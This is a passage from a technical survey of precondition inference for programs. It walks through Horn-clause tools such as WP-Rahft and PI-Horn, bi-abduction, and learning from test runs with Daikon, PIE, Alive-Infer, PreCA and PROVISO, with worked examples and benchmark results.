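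P-Gen may never finish, because each refinement can lead to another overlap. This happened often with the first two theorem provers that Seghir and Kroening tried. These provers handled statements about "all" or "some" elements badly, so the tool resorted to tests of individual elements and failed to generalise. A third prover, Z3, solved many of these cases.

### Splitting the inputs and storing the complement

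Kafle, Gallagher and colleagues (2018), in *An iterative approach to precondition inference using constrained Horn clauses*, use standard polyhedra to over-approximate the bad inputs and then take the complement as a formula. That step is exact, so all the imprecision comes from the over-approximation. Their tool, WP-Rahft, tries to reduce it by rewriting the program before analysing it. One of their examples is:

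```
if a ≤ 100 then a := 100 − a else a := a − 100;
while a ≥ 1 do (a := a − 1; b := b − 2);
assert b ≠ 0
```

The loop runs |a − 100| times for the original a and subtracts 2 from b each time, so the assert fails exactly when b = |2a − 200|. These bad inputs form a V in the plane. The smallest polyhedron that contains a V also contains everything between its arms, so with a single polyhedron the tool would reject all the safe inputs there. But a polyhedron can represent each arm exactly, because each arm is a straight line.

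WP-Rahft first translates the program into constrained Horn clauses. These are rules of the form "if the program can reach this point with these values, it can reach that point with those values". Three transformations then work on the rules:

- **Partial evaluation** makes several copies of a rule for different situations. In the example, it splits the starting states into the cases a ≤ 99, a ≤ 100 and a ≥ 101. Together these still cover every input, so the complement at this stage is "false".
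- **Constraint specialisation** narrows each case to the inputs that can lead to the error. The case a ≤ 99 gains the condition 2a + b = 200, the case a ≥ 101 gains 2a − b = 200, and the case a ≤ 100 shrinks to a = 100, b = 0. The complement of these three is b ≠ |2a − 200|, the weakest precondition.
- **Trace elimination** takes one failing path out of the program and notes its starting condition separately. The example does not need this, but removing a path can force a further split in programs that partial evaluation alone leaves whole.

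Constraint specialisation has to carry facts both forwards and backwards, because a backward analysis alone loses the program's constraints on `a`, and a forward analysis alone loses the `assert`'s condition on `b`. *Combining Forward and Backward Abstract Interpretation of Horn Clauses* (Bakhirkin and Monniaux, 2017) describes the standard technique, query-answer transformation, which rewrites the rules so that an ordinary forward analysis also carries information backwards from the error.

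Kafle and colleagues tested WP-Rahft on 241 programs. For 188 of them, the authors of the benchmarks had supplied a starting condition under which the program is safe. Kafle and colleagues deleted that condition and let the tool infer one:

| Extra rounds, each with trace elimination | Precondition other than "false" | Admits all the original inputs | Timeouts (5 minutes) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
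| 0 | 119 | 101 | 0 | 1.45 s |
| 1 | 143 | 125 | 3 | 14.69 s |
| 2 | 156 | 129 | 10 | 27.52 s |
| 3 | 160 | 131 | 16 | 36.73 s |

The first extra round improves the results enough to justify the added time, but the third adds only four programs. The other 53 programs were unsafe as supplied. WP-Rahft found a precondition other than "false" for 29 of them, which brings the total to 189 of 241.

### Re-analysing only the undecided inputs

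WP-Rahft looks only at the bad inputs, so it cannot tell how much of its over-approximation is really safe. Its successor, PI-Horn, also over-approximates the inputs that finish safely, as P-Gen does. Kafle, Gange and colleagues (2021), in *Transformation-Enabled Precondition Inference*, use the two sets to sort the inputs:

- An input in the "can finish" set but not in the "can fail" set is safe.
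- An input in the "can fail" set but not in the "can finish" set is unsafe.
- An input in both is undecided, and the next round analyses the program for these inputs alone.

The loop with a and b from the beginning, which lowers both by 1 while a ≥ 1 and then asserts b ≥ 0, takes two rounds if the tool applies only partial evaluation in the first and only constraint specialisation in the second:

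| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to analyse | all | b ≥ 0 and a ≥ 1 |
| Can finish | b ≥ 0 | b ≥ a and a ≥ 1 |
| Can fail | b < 0 or a ≥ 1 | b ≥ 0 and a > b |
| Safe | b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 | b ≥ a and a ≥ 1 |
| Unsafe | b < 0 | b ≥ 0 and a > b |
| Undecided | b ≥ 0 and a ≥ 1 | none |

In round 1, partial evaluation separates the inputs that skip the loop from those that enter it. This settles every input that skips the loop. It also settles every input with a negative b, because b only decreases. The inputs a = 2, b = 3 and a = 2, b = 1 are still undecided.

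Round 2 needs a fact that relates a and b. A failing run enters its last loop iteration with a = 1 and b ≤ 0, so a > b. Each step back through the loop adds 1 to both variables, so a > b must also have held at the start. The same reasoning from a successful finish gives b ≥ a at the start. No input satisfies both conditions, so no input remains undecided. The safe inputs from the two rounds together make up the exact precondition.

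The order of the transformations matters. Applying constraint specialisation straight after partial evaluation gives the exact answer in a single round. The published experiments use that order and leave trace elimination, which is more computationally intensive, until last.

PI-Horn stops when no input is undecided or when a round fails to shrink the undecided set. On 261 integer programs, it found the exact condition for 176, including 58 that needed no refinement. For another 43, it found a useful condition that is not known to be exact. It returned nothing useful for 20 and ran out of time on 22.

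Kafle and colleagues compare these 219 successes with 218 for WP-Rahft, but PI-Horn's total includes five programs for which it found only a condition that guarantees failure. Counting only conditions that guarantee safety, PI-Horn succeeded on 214 programs and WP-Rahft on 218. PI-Horn's advantage is the quality of its conditions. Of the 176 programs for which it found the exact condition, WP-Rahft's condition was also exact for 58. That comparison slightly favours PI-Horn, since it leaves out any program for which only WP-Rahft found the exact condition, but the gap is large. Both tools took about half a minute per program on average.

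### Bi-abduction: preconditions on memory

All these methods reason mainly about numbers, but many crashes in C programs happen because a pointer does not point to allocated memory. In 2009, Cristiano Calcagno and colleagues introduced bi-abduction, which infers preconditions about memory.

It uses separation logic. In this logic, x ↦ 1 means that x points to an allocated cell holding 1, x ↦ _ means that the cell may hold anything, and P * Q means that P and Q describe separate parts of memory. Suppose the analysis has established A at some point in the code, and the next statement requires G. Bi-abduction looks for a missing part M and a leftover part F such that

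A * M ⊢ G * F

where ⊢ means "implies". The missing part becomes an additional precondition, and the leftover part describes the memory that the statement does not touch.

Take a procedure that writes 1 to the cell at x and then writes 2 to the cell at y. The analysis begins with an empty A. The first write requires x ↦ _, so this is missing and goes into the precondition. After the write, A is x ↦ 1. The second write requires y ↦ _, and the question is now

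x ↦ 1 * M ⊢ y ↦ _ * F

One answer is M = y ↦ _ and F = x ↦ 1. The precondition is therefore x ↦ _ * y ↦ _, meaning that x and y point to different allocated cells.

That precondition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because the procedure would also run without error if x and y pointed to the same cell. If the procedure freed the cells instead of writing to them, x and y would have to point to different cells, since freeing the same cell twice is an error. Seghir and Kroening call scalability a major advantage of bi-abduction, but note that its preconditions are not exact and may need refining.

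Loops again require generalisation, for instance from "x points to a cell that points to a cell" to "x points to a linked list". The generalised precondition can admit unsafe inputs, so the method checks it with a forward analysis before accepting it.

Facebook's analyser Infer grew out of this work. It analyses each procedure separately and stores the procedure's precondition and postcondition as a summary, which it uses wherever other code calls that procedure. When the code changes, Infer needs to re-analyse only the changed procedures and those that depend on them. If it cannot find a safe precondition for a procedure, it can report a possible bug there.

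### Choosing a method and reading a failed result

The abstract domain limits which conditions a tool can find. Allowing an "or" widens the choice, but each "or" adds cases to analyse. Before every new round, PI-Horn has to rewrite its undecided set as a list of cases. This list could in principle be huge, although the longest in the experiments had 11 cases. More splitting does not always save time. On a model of the Fischer protocol, which controls access to a shared resource, trace elimination cut WP-Rahft's rounds from four to three but increased its running time from 8 seconds to 35.

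When a tool that infers sufficient preconditions returns "false", the tool may have been too imprecise, or the program may have no safe input. In one group of WP-Rahft's benchmarks, each program started in a state that leads to an error. Kafle and colleagues removed that starting condition, but the tool still returned "false" for 24 of the 36 programs. They suspect that some of these programs contain a bug that no input avoids. In that case, the programmer can take "false" as a sign that the mistake is inside the code. For a tool that infers necessary preconditions, such as Clousot, the uninformative answer is "true".

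When P-Gen fails, it returns no precondition, because it is designed to find an exact one and has none until its two sets separate. The other iterative tools, WP-Rahft and PI-Horn, end every round with a valid sufficient precondition, so a user can stop early and take the latest one. In its experiments, WP-Rahft returned the precondition from the previous round when a round timed out.

A condition that looks like a success can also be worthless if the program never finishes. Kafle and colleagues give this example:

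```
while a ≥ 0 do
    if a ≤ 9 then a := a + 1
    else if a = 10 then a := 5
    else return;
assert false
```

If a is negative, the assert fails. If a is from 0 to 10, the program runs forever, and if a is 11 or more, it returns. A tool that only excludes the failing inputs reports a ≥ 0 as the precondition, although the program never returns for 11 of those inputs. PI-Horn can detect these 11 because they are neither among the inputs that can finish nor among those that can fail.

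This also changes how to interpret a case that Kafle and colleagues count in WP-Rahft's favour. If every input in the "can finish" set is also in the "can fail" set, PI-Horn reports "false", while WP-Rahft may still return a condition. But any input that satisfies that condition is outside both sets, so the program runs forever on it.

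## Learning a precondition from test runs

Every method that works backwards needs the source code and a rule for each kind of statement in it. To learn a precondition from test runs, a tool only has to run the code. This suits the C string library, whose functions use special machine instructions wherever they can and differ from one platform to the next. Sankaranarayanan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Inference of Likely Data Preconditions over Predicates by Tree Learning*, tested a procedure with four steps on it:

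1. Choose features. A feature is a yes-or-no test on the input, such as x ≤ 5 for a program or, for a neural network, whether a particular neuron is on.
2. Run the code on many inputs.
3. Label each run good or bad. Whatever decides the label is the oracle. If the postcondition is "no runtime error", a tool that detects crashes will do.
4. Fit a Boolean formula over the features that is true for the good inputs and false for the bad ones.

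For the division program, the features x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 5 are enough:

| x ≤ 5 | x ≥ 5 | Inputs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 4 and below | good |
| no | yes | 6 and above | good |
| yes | yes | 5 | bad |

The formula "not both" fits all three rows, and it means x ≠ 5. Random testing would almost never produce the third row, so Sankaranarayanan and colleagues first pick a combination of answers and then have a solver find inputs that match it.

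### The strcpy example

The C function strcpy(a, b) copies the string at b into the memory at a. A C string ends with a null character, and strcpy copies everything up to and including it:

```
char *strcpy(char *a, char *b) {
    char *c = a, *d = b;
    while (*d) *c++ = *d++;
    *c = 0;
    return a;
}
```

If b has no null character, the function reads past the end of b, and if a is too small, it writes past the end of a. A C pointer doesn't record the size of the memory it points to or the length of the string stored there, so the method adds instrumentation variables for both. The variable size(a) is the number of characters allocated at a, and len(a) is the position of the first null character. By convention, len(a) ≥ size(a) means that the memory allocated at a contains no null character.

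The example uses five features:

- p1: len(a) = 0
- p2: len(b) < len(a)
- p3: size(a) ≤ len(a)
- p4: size(b) ≤ len(b)
- p5: size(a) ≤ len(b)

Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways, but some combinations contradict themselves. If p2 and p5 are true and p3 is false, then len(b) < len(a) < size(a) ≤ len(b), which is impossible. The solver rejects such combinations, and 18 remain. For each of these it supplies suitable numbers, and the tool allocates memory of those sizes, fills it with random characters and runs strcpy. Five of the 18 rows might look like this:

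| size(a) | len(a) | size(b) | len(b) | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | Overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

One failing run is enough to label a combination bad. Of the 18 combinations, 14 are bad and 4 are good. (The published table marks the combination in the last row as an overflow. That must be a slip, because strcpy never reads the old contents of a, and the published formula also counts this case as safe.)

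A standard algorithm called ID3 then turns the table into a decision tree. At each step it picks the feature that reduces the uncertainty about the outcome the most. It measures the uncertainty of a table with p good and n bad rows by its entropy:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 0 if all rows have the same outcome and 1 if half are good and half are bad. For the whole table it is I(4, 14) = 0.76. Splitting on p5 gives ten rows that are all bad, with entropy 0, and eight rows that are half good and half bad, with entropy 1. The weighted average is 8/18 = 0.44, so the split gains 0.32. Splitting on p4 gains 0.27, and no other feature gains more than 0.04. The algorithm therefore starts with p5 and then uses p4, which separates the remaining eight rows perfectly:

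```
size(a) ≤ len(b)?
    yes: overflow
    no:  size(b) ≤ len(b)?
             yes: overflow
             no:  safe
```

The learned precondition is size(a) > len(b) and size(b) > len(b). This means a must have room for the whole string in b, and b must contain a null character. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues note that this matches the manual page. The C standard also forbids overlapping buffers, but their prototype cannot learn that condition because it assumes that different pointers never share memory.

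### Results on the C library

In the experiments, the tool generated features automatically by comparing every pair of numerical variables and comparing each variable with zero. This produces 19 true-or-false features for a function with two string arguments. Of their 524,288 combinations of values, only 150 can occur. For most functions with three or more arguments, the tool stopped after sampling 301 combinations. It ran about 1,000 tests per combination and used the memory checker valgrind to determine whether each test passed.

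The results table lists 31 functions, and the tool learned the exact precondition for 29 of them (the text gives 28 out of 30). Some learned preconditions were weaker than the manual's but still correct. The manual for strcmp, which compares two strings, requires both strings to have a null character. The tool found that only one string needs it, provided the other string's memory extends at least as far as that null character. The function stops at the first difference, so it never reads past the null character.

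### Why bad runs help

An older approach uses only unlabeled runs. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) describes Daikon, a tool that records the values of variables at certain points in a program, such as the start of a procedure. Daikon checks these values against a list of templates, such as "x lies between a and b", "x = ay + bz + c" or "the array is sorted". It drops a template as soon as one run violates it and reports the rest, except those that a statistical test attributes to chance.

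One example from Ernst and colleagues is a program that adds up the N elements of an array B. Its textbook precondition is N ≥ 0. They ran the program on 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements, each between −100 and 100. For the start of the program, Daikon reported that N equals the size of B, that N is between 7 and 13, and that every element is at least −100. The first condition matters for correctness, but the textbook leaves it out. The other two only describe the test arrays. When they used 100 arrays with more varied lengths and values, Daikon no longer reported those two and reported N ≥ 0.

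Without bad runs, a tool cannot distinguish an input that nobody tried from one that would crash the program, because both are missing from the data. In the division program, good runs at 1, 2, 4 and 7 fit the range from 1 to 7. That range needlessly excludes 8, and it includes 5, which causes the crash. A single bad run at 5 would show that the range is wrong.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect learned preconditions to depend less than learned invariants on how thorough the tests are, because a precondition separates safe inputs from unsafe ones, and tests can provide examples of both. An invariant separates the states that a program can reach from those it cannot, and no test can prove that a state is unreachable.

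### Adding features on demand

Fixed features limit which preconditions a tool can learn. *Data-Driven Precondition Inference with Learned Features* (Padhi, Sharma and Millstein, 2016) removed this limit with a tool called PIE, which creates features as it needs them. *Data-Driven Learning of Invariants and Specifications* (Padhi, 2020) illustrates PIE with String.sub, a function in the programming language OCaml that takes a string s, a start position i1 and a length i2, and returns the i2 characters of s starting at position i1. It raises an exception if the requested part doesn't exist.

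Suppose there are eight tests on the string "pie" and four features. The last column shows a fifth feature that PIE will add later:

| i1, i2 | Run | i1 < 0 | i1 > 0 | i2 < 0 | i2 > 0 | i1 + i2 ≤ length of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | good | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | good | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | good | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1, 1 | good | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
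| −1, 0 | bad | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 1, −1 | bad | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 3 | bad | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2, 2 | bad | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The tests (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same values for the first four features, but (1, 1) is a good run and the other two are bad. This is a conflict, and any formula or decision tree over those four features must misclassify at least one of the tests. According to Padhi, earlier methods would return "i1 and i2 are not negative, and at least one of them is 0". This formula rejects (1, 1), which is safe, and accepts (0, 5), which fails. More tests would not help, since the features contain no information about the string's length.

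PIE uses the conflict to search for a new feature. It has a set of building blocks for each data type, such as 0, + and ≤ for integers and "length" for strings. It tries the expressions it can build from them, shortest first, until it finds one that is true for the good tests in the conflict and false for the bad ones. Here, i1 + i2 ≤ length of s qualifies. PIE repeats this until no conflicts remain.

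It then has to combine the features into a formula. The formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a feature, a negated feature, or several of these joined by "or". The learner first tries clauses with a single feature:

1. It lists every feature and its negation, which gives ten clauses.
2. It deletes each clause that is false for some good test. Three remain: "not i1 < 0", "not i2 < 0" and "i1 + i2 ≤ length of s".
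3. It keeps choosing the clause that rejects the most bad tests still left. The clause about the length rejects two, and the others reject one each. After three choices, no bad test is left.

The result is i1 ≥ 0, i2 ≥ 0 and i1 + i2 ≤ length of s, which is the correct precondition. If single features had not been enough, the learner would have tried clauses with two features, then three, and so on.

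The formula is always sufficient and necessary for the tests that PIE was given, but this isn't guaranteed for other inputs. If the building blocks can express a condition that separates the good tests from the bad ones, PIE will find one given enough time and memory. This assumes a deterministic program, because no feature can separate two runs that start from the same input but end differently.

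Padhi tested PIE on 101 tasks from three OCaml modules for lists, strings and balanced trees. Each task paired a function with an outcome, such as raising an exception or returning an empty list, and PIE had to learn when that outcome occurs. It started with no features and used 6,400 random tests per task. In 87 cases the result agreed with the documentation, and for two tree functions it also revealed an exception missing from the documentation. For the function that builds a tree from two smaller ones, PIE learned that an exception occurs if their heights differ by more than 1, and so inferred the definition of "balanced" without being given it.

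Finding short features and combining them in a separate step saves a lot of work. *Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference with Automatic Feature Synthesis* (Padhi and Millstein, 2017) uses the same method to find loop invariants, the facts that hold at the start of every pass through a loop. In Padhi's experiments, the tool solved 84 of 89 verification problems, averaging 28 seconds on those it solved. A version that searched for each whole condition as a single expression solved 61 and averaged 567 seconds.

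### A weak condition or a short one

Once a tool can create its own features, it can learn very long preconditions, which are hard to read. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* describes preconditions built from features as often unnatural and difficult for people to reason about. Long preconditions also slow down a compiler, which has to evaluate a peephole optimisation's precondition everywhere it might apply the optimisation. A shorter, stronger condition is faster to evaluate but misses some places where the optimisation would be valid.

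*Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM* (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2016) describes a developer who proposed an optimisation for LLVM, a widely used compiler, with a one-part precondition. Alive, a tool that checks such optimisations, found a counterexample. After several revisions the developer found a valid precondition, but it had six parts and still excluded many cases in which the optimisation works.

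Their tool, Alive-Infer, adapts PIE to this problem and gives developers a choice of preconditions. One of its examples replaces "multiply X by C1, then divide by C2" with "divide X by C2 ÷ C1". All divisions round down, and C1 and C2 are constants known at compile time, while X is not. With C1 = 2 and C2 = 4, both versions compute X ÷ 2. With C1 = 2 and C2 = 3, C2 ÷ C1 rounds down to 1, so for X = 1 the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 1.

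Each training example is a choice of constants, and a solver labels it good only if the replacement is correct for every possible X, whereas a test run checks only one X. Evaluating some features can crash the compiler, such as C2 ÷ C1 = 0 when C1 is 0, so Alive-Infer uses "unsafe" as a third answer besides yes and no.

Suppose the tool has learned only the features C1 < C2 and C2 ÷ C1 = 0. The good pair (2, 4) and the bad pair (2, 3) are in conflict, because the first feature is true and the second is false for both. PIE would return nothing at this stage, but Alive-Infer can propose a partial precondition, which rejects every bad example and accepts some of the good ones. One such precondition is "C1 ≥ C2 and C2 ÷ C1 ≠ 0", which for nonzero constants means C1 = C2. The weakest precondition is that C1 is nonzero and divides C2 without remainder, and the tool needs another feature to find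 it.

The tool reports partial preconditions as soon as the solver confirms them, and continues until it finds a weakest one. Menendez and Nagarakatte ran it on 174 optimisations that came with a handwritten precondition. Within 1,000 seconds per optimisation, it found the weakest precondition for 133 of them and at least a partial one for 164. In 73 cases, its precondition was weaker than the handwritten one.

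### How learning goes wrong

Suppose a tool tries to learn the precondition of the division program with only the features x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. These features can't distinguish 4 from 5, although only 5 crashes the program. If a test uses 5, the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues labels all positive numbers bad and returns x ≤ 0, which is safe but far too strong. If no test uses 5, the method returns "true", which allows the crash. The features are inadequate in both cases, and whether the result is safe depends on the tests.

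Missing features explain both failures on the C library. For example, strcat appends one string to another, so the target needs more room than the two lengths combined. The tool's features compare only two variables at a time, and no set of such comparisons can guarantee enough room unless one of the strings is empty. The learned precondition was therefore safe but too strong. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest plotting the numeric values from good and bad runs as points and looking for a plane that separates them. For strcat, the plane was size = sum of the two lengths, and adding it as a feature gave the correct precondition.

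PIE can build that feature from + and ≤, but its building blocks cannot express a statement about all the elements of a list. In ten of its 14 failures on the OCaml modules, the precondition needed such a statement. For example, flattening a list of lists gives an empty list exactly when every inner list is empty. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) replaces the fixed building blocks with a large language model, which writes a candidate specification from the tests and the values recorded before and after each call. A model checker then looks for counterexamples within preset bounds and returns any it finds to the language model.

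Poor test coverage tends to make a precondition too weak, because bad inputs go unnoticed. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues filled their strings with completely random characters, the tool learned only 14 of the 31 preconditions exactly, and 14 others were too weak. Two random strings nearly always differ early, so strcmp stops long before it reaches the end of either one, and strings without a null character look harmless. Drawing the characters for each test from a pool of about ten made matching strings common enough to expose the problem, and the tool then learned 29 preconditions exactly.

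Padhi's tests had a similar gap. Their random integers only ranged from −4 to 4, so PIE did not learn that String.make raises an exception when the requested string is longer than the system allows. In a slide presentation, Menguy (2022) says that methods based on executions have no clear guarantees, and proposes a learner that actively chooses its tests.

A formula can also fit every test by coincidence. In the String.sub example, i1 + i2 ≠ 4 separates the conflicting tests as well as the correct feature does, because i1 and i2 add up to 4 in both bad tests. PIE lowers this risk by preferring short expressions and by using up to 16 conflicting tests at a time. It produced more incorrect preconditions when Padhi gave it only one good and one bad test per conflict. Giving it all the conflicting tests at once made it run out of time or memory more often, because it then had to find the entire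 precondition as one expression.

Adding more building blocks can supply missing features, but it makes this kind of overfitting worse. Padhi found problems that synthesis tools could solve with a small set of building blocks but not with a larger one, because a larger set allows more expressions that fit the examples by coincidence. His remedy is to search with several sets in parallel, so that a small set can succeed where a large one fails.

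## Choosing the tests and checking the learned precondition

A learner cannot account for a failure that no test has triggered. If a tool tries 10,000 random 32-bit integers on the division program, it has about a 1 in 430,000 chance of trying x = 5, so it will almost certainly return "true" as the precondition. It needs a better way to choose its tests, or an independent check on the precondition it has learned.

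### Tests that separate the remaining candidates

Suppose a program runs without crashing when x is 1, 2, 4 and 7. The conditions "true" and "x ≠ 5" both fit these runs. A run at 5 would rule out one of them. If the program crashes, "true" is wrong, and if it doesn't, "x ≠ 5" is too strong. A run at 3 wouldn't help choose between them, because both conditions accept 3.

*A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) presents PreCA, a tool that chooses every test this way, apart from a few inputs at the start that are likely to be good. The idea comes from constraint acquisition, in which a computer works out the rules of a problem by asking a person to classify examples. This can take thousands of questions, too many for a person, but PreCA gets the answers by running the program.

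PreCA starts with a fixed stock of candidate constraints and looks for a selection that gives the precondition when joined by "and". Each test narrows the choice:

- After a good run, PreCA discards every constraint that the input violates.
- After a bad run, it knows that the precondition includes at least one of the constraints that the input violates.

One of their examples is a C function that adds up the first n elements of the array at l, where n cannot be negative:

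```
int sum(int *l, uint n) {
    int res = 0;
    for (uint i = 0; i < n; i++) res = res + l[i];
    return res;
}
```

The stock has eight constraints. Four are simple: l is valid (meaning not null), l is null, n = 0, and n ≠ 0. The other four have the form "if n = 0 (or n ≠ 0), then l is valid (or null)". The tests go like this:

| l | n | Run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 1 | good | discard "l is null", "n = 0" and "if n ≠ 0, l is null" |
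| null | 1 | bad | keep "l is valid" or "if n ≠ 0, l is valid", or both |
| null | 0 | good | discard "l is valid", "n ≠ 0" and "if n = 0, l is valid" |
| valid | 0 | good | discard "if n = 0, l is null" |

Only "if n ≠ 0, l is valid" remains, and this is the weakest precondition. (The published example stops after the third test, which leaves "if n = 0, l is null" undecided. The fourth test settles it.)

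PreCA stops when no test could separate two of the remaining conditions. If the stock can express the weakest precondition, no good or bad run can eliminate it, because it agrees with all of them. Any other condition that survives to the end must be equivalent to it. PreCA therefore returns the weakest precondition as long as the stock can express it and every test run finishes. PreCA treats a run that exceeds a time limit as bad. The result may then exclude good inputs that run slowly, but it is still sufficient.

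This guarantee depends heavily on the stock, and Menguy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove in advance that a stock is expressive enough. Their standard constraints compare integers only with zero and with each other, and PreCA tries only integers whose absolute value is at most the number of integer inputs. The division program has one input, so PreCA tries only −1, 0 and 1. All three runs are good, so PreCA would return "true", just like the tool with random tests.

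Adding a constraint for every possible constant would create too many constraints to manage. In a case study on a cryptographic function, Menguy and colleagues read the source code, found that one field was a numeric code from 0 to 7, and added comparisons with 8 by hand. PreCA then needed 426 tests and almost ten minutes.

### Results on find_first_of and other C functions

The function find_first_of takes an array a of length m and an array b of length n, and looks for the first element of a that also occurs in b. In simplified form, it works like this:

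```
find_first_of(a, m, b, n):
    for i := 0 to m − 1 do
        wanted := a[i]
        for j := 0 to n − 1 do
            if b[j] = wanted then return i
    return m
```

If m > 0, the function reads a, so a must be valid. If n > 0 as well, it reads b, so b must also be valid. Menguy and colleagues tested four tools on this task without giving them the source code. One was their own version of a 2015 method by Gehr, Dimitrov and Vechev, which also generates its own tests.

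| Tool | Tests | Time | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daikon | 100 | 39 s | n ≠ 0 and m ≠ n |
| Daikon | 1,000 | 409 s | true |
| Daikon | 10,000 | over 1 hour | true |
| PIE | 100 | 34 s | m ≤ 1, or: a valid and (n ≤ 1 or b valid) |
| PIE | 1,000 | 282 s | m ≤ 0, or: a valid and (n ≤ 1 or b valid) |
| PIE | 10,000 | 900 s | exact |
| Gehr et al. | 177 | 700 s | m ≤ 0, or: a valid and (n = 0, or n > 0 and b valid) |
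| PreCA | 45 | 172 s | exact |

Daikon looks only for patterns in good runs, and more tests did not help it. PIE's condition after 1,000 tests is wrong in just one situation, when m > 0, a is valid, n = 1 and b is null. PIE needed ten times as many random tests to correct this. The condition from Gehr's method is sufficient, because it never allows a crash, but it is not the weakest, because when m > 0 it rejects every negative n, although the function then never reads b.

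The full benchmark has 50 C functions, including all those in the C string library. Of these, 44 have a second task with an explicit postcondition, such as a nonzero return value. The table shows how many weakest preconditions each tool found when given up to an hour per task, averaged over ten runs for Daikon, PIE and Gehr's method.

| Tool | No runtime error (50 tasks) | Explicit postcondition (44 tasks) |
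|---|---|---|
| Daikon, 100 random tests | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| PIE, 100 random tests | 17.7 | 5.3 |
| Gehr et al. | 26.1 | 10.3 |
| PreCA, 100 random tests | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| P-Gen, which needs the source code | 37 | 15 |
| PreCA, choosing its own tests | 46 | 18 |

A hundred random tests is very few for Daikon and PIE, so the table understates how well they can do. When Menguy and colleagues gave PreCA's tests to Gehr's method, it found 46 and 18, the same as PreCA. This suggests that the gap between PreCA and Gehr's method comes from the tests, not the learning.

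Tests that work well for one learner may work poorly for another. PIE dropped to 5 and 3 with PreCA's tests alone, but reached 28.4 and 11.3 with both sets of tests. PreCA's tests only have to separate the constraints in its own stock, whereas PIE invents features and probably needs more examples to rule out bad ones.

The stock was too limited for some of the explicit postconditions. PreCA found a sufficient precondition in seven further cases, but found no correct one for 19 of the 44 tasks, even though it never ran out of time on them. A larger stock slows the search. With the largest stock, PreCA found 46 of the 50 conditions for "no runtime error" in an hour but only 8 in one second, compared with 33 in one second with a stock tailored to each function. Allowing up to ten constraints joined by "or" reduced the one-hour result with the largest stock from 46 to 19.

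The choice of oracle matters as much as the choice of tests. PreCA's oracle detects divisions by zero and accesses to memory that the program may not read or write. It usually misses buffer overflows, because the extra characters land in memory that the program is allowed to use. The manual for strcat, which appends one string to another, forbids the strings to overlap. PreCA inferred that both strings must be valid and that they may overlap only if the appended string is empty. Menguy and colleagues call this the "real" weakest precondition, but a caller must also ensure that the target has enough room, which this precondition doesn't require. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues learned that requirement because they used a memory checker, but they assumed that strings never overlap.

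### Correct modulo a test generator

PreCA chooses tests to decide between candidates. In another approach, a learner proposes a complete precondition and a separate tool tries to refute it. *Learning Stateful Preconditions Modulo a Test Generator* (Astorga, Madhusudan and colleagues, 2019) judges a precondition by whether it is safe, meaning it rejects every bad input, and maximal, meaning it accepts every good one. For a deterministic program, a safe precondition is sufficient and a maximal one is necessary, so one that is both is the weakest precondition.

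No one can test every input of a realistic program, so a learned precondition has to come with a weaker guarantee. A precondition is correct modulo a test generator if that generator cannot find an input that shows it to be unsafe or not maximal. Astorga, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Contracts Correct Modulo a Test Generator*, add that the generator should be deterministic and have fixed resources. They place the guarantee between a formal proof, which is hard to automate for large code, and learning from a fixed set of tests, which usually gives no measure of accuracy.

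The tool from the 2019 paper, PROVISO, learns decision trees and goes back to the test generator after each proposal. On the division program, such a loop could run like this:

1. The learner proposes "true". The generator finds 5, which the condition accepts and which crashes the program.
2. The learner proposes x ≤ 4. The generator finds 6, which the condition rejects although the run is good.
3. The learner proposes x ≠ 5. The generator finds nothing wrong, and the loop stops.

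A generator that looked only for crashes would have accepted x ≤ 4 in the second step, and one that tried only random numbers would probably have accepted "true" in the first. Pex, a test generator from Microsoft, uses symbolic execution, which expresses the conditions along a path in terms of the inputs and solves them. It can find 5 by solving x − 3 − 2 = 0.

In *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation*, Dinella, Lahiri and Naik turn a copy of the method's own code into a function that returns "true" wherever the original finishes normally and "false" wherever it deliberately throws an exception. The test generator EvoSuite then looks for inputs that crash the copy. For each crash, the tool inserts a check, such as "if val is null, return false", just before the line responsible. It repeats this until EvoSuite finds no more crashes. Finally, it deletes any code that doesn't affect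 the test results.

Running the test generator again is worthwhile. In 2,198 of the 17,871 Java methods the tool processed, later rounds exposed a total of 4,517 crashes that the first round had missed. The inserted checks probably helped EvoSuite get past the early crashes and reach other parts of the code.

Dinella and colleagues compared three tools on 39 methods from a C# project for large integers, which they translated into Java by hand for their own tool. They used Pex to look for mistakes in the results:

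| Tool | Safe | Maximal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daikon | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| PROVISO | 37 | 34 | 34 |
| Dinella et al. | 34 | 32 | 32 |

All seven of their tool's failures happened because EvoSuite missed relevant inputs. Those preconditions were correct modulo EvoSuite but incorrect modulo Pex. The guarantee therefore means little unless the user knows which test generator it depends on.

### Preconditions that people can read

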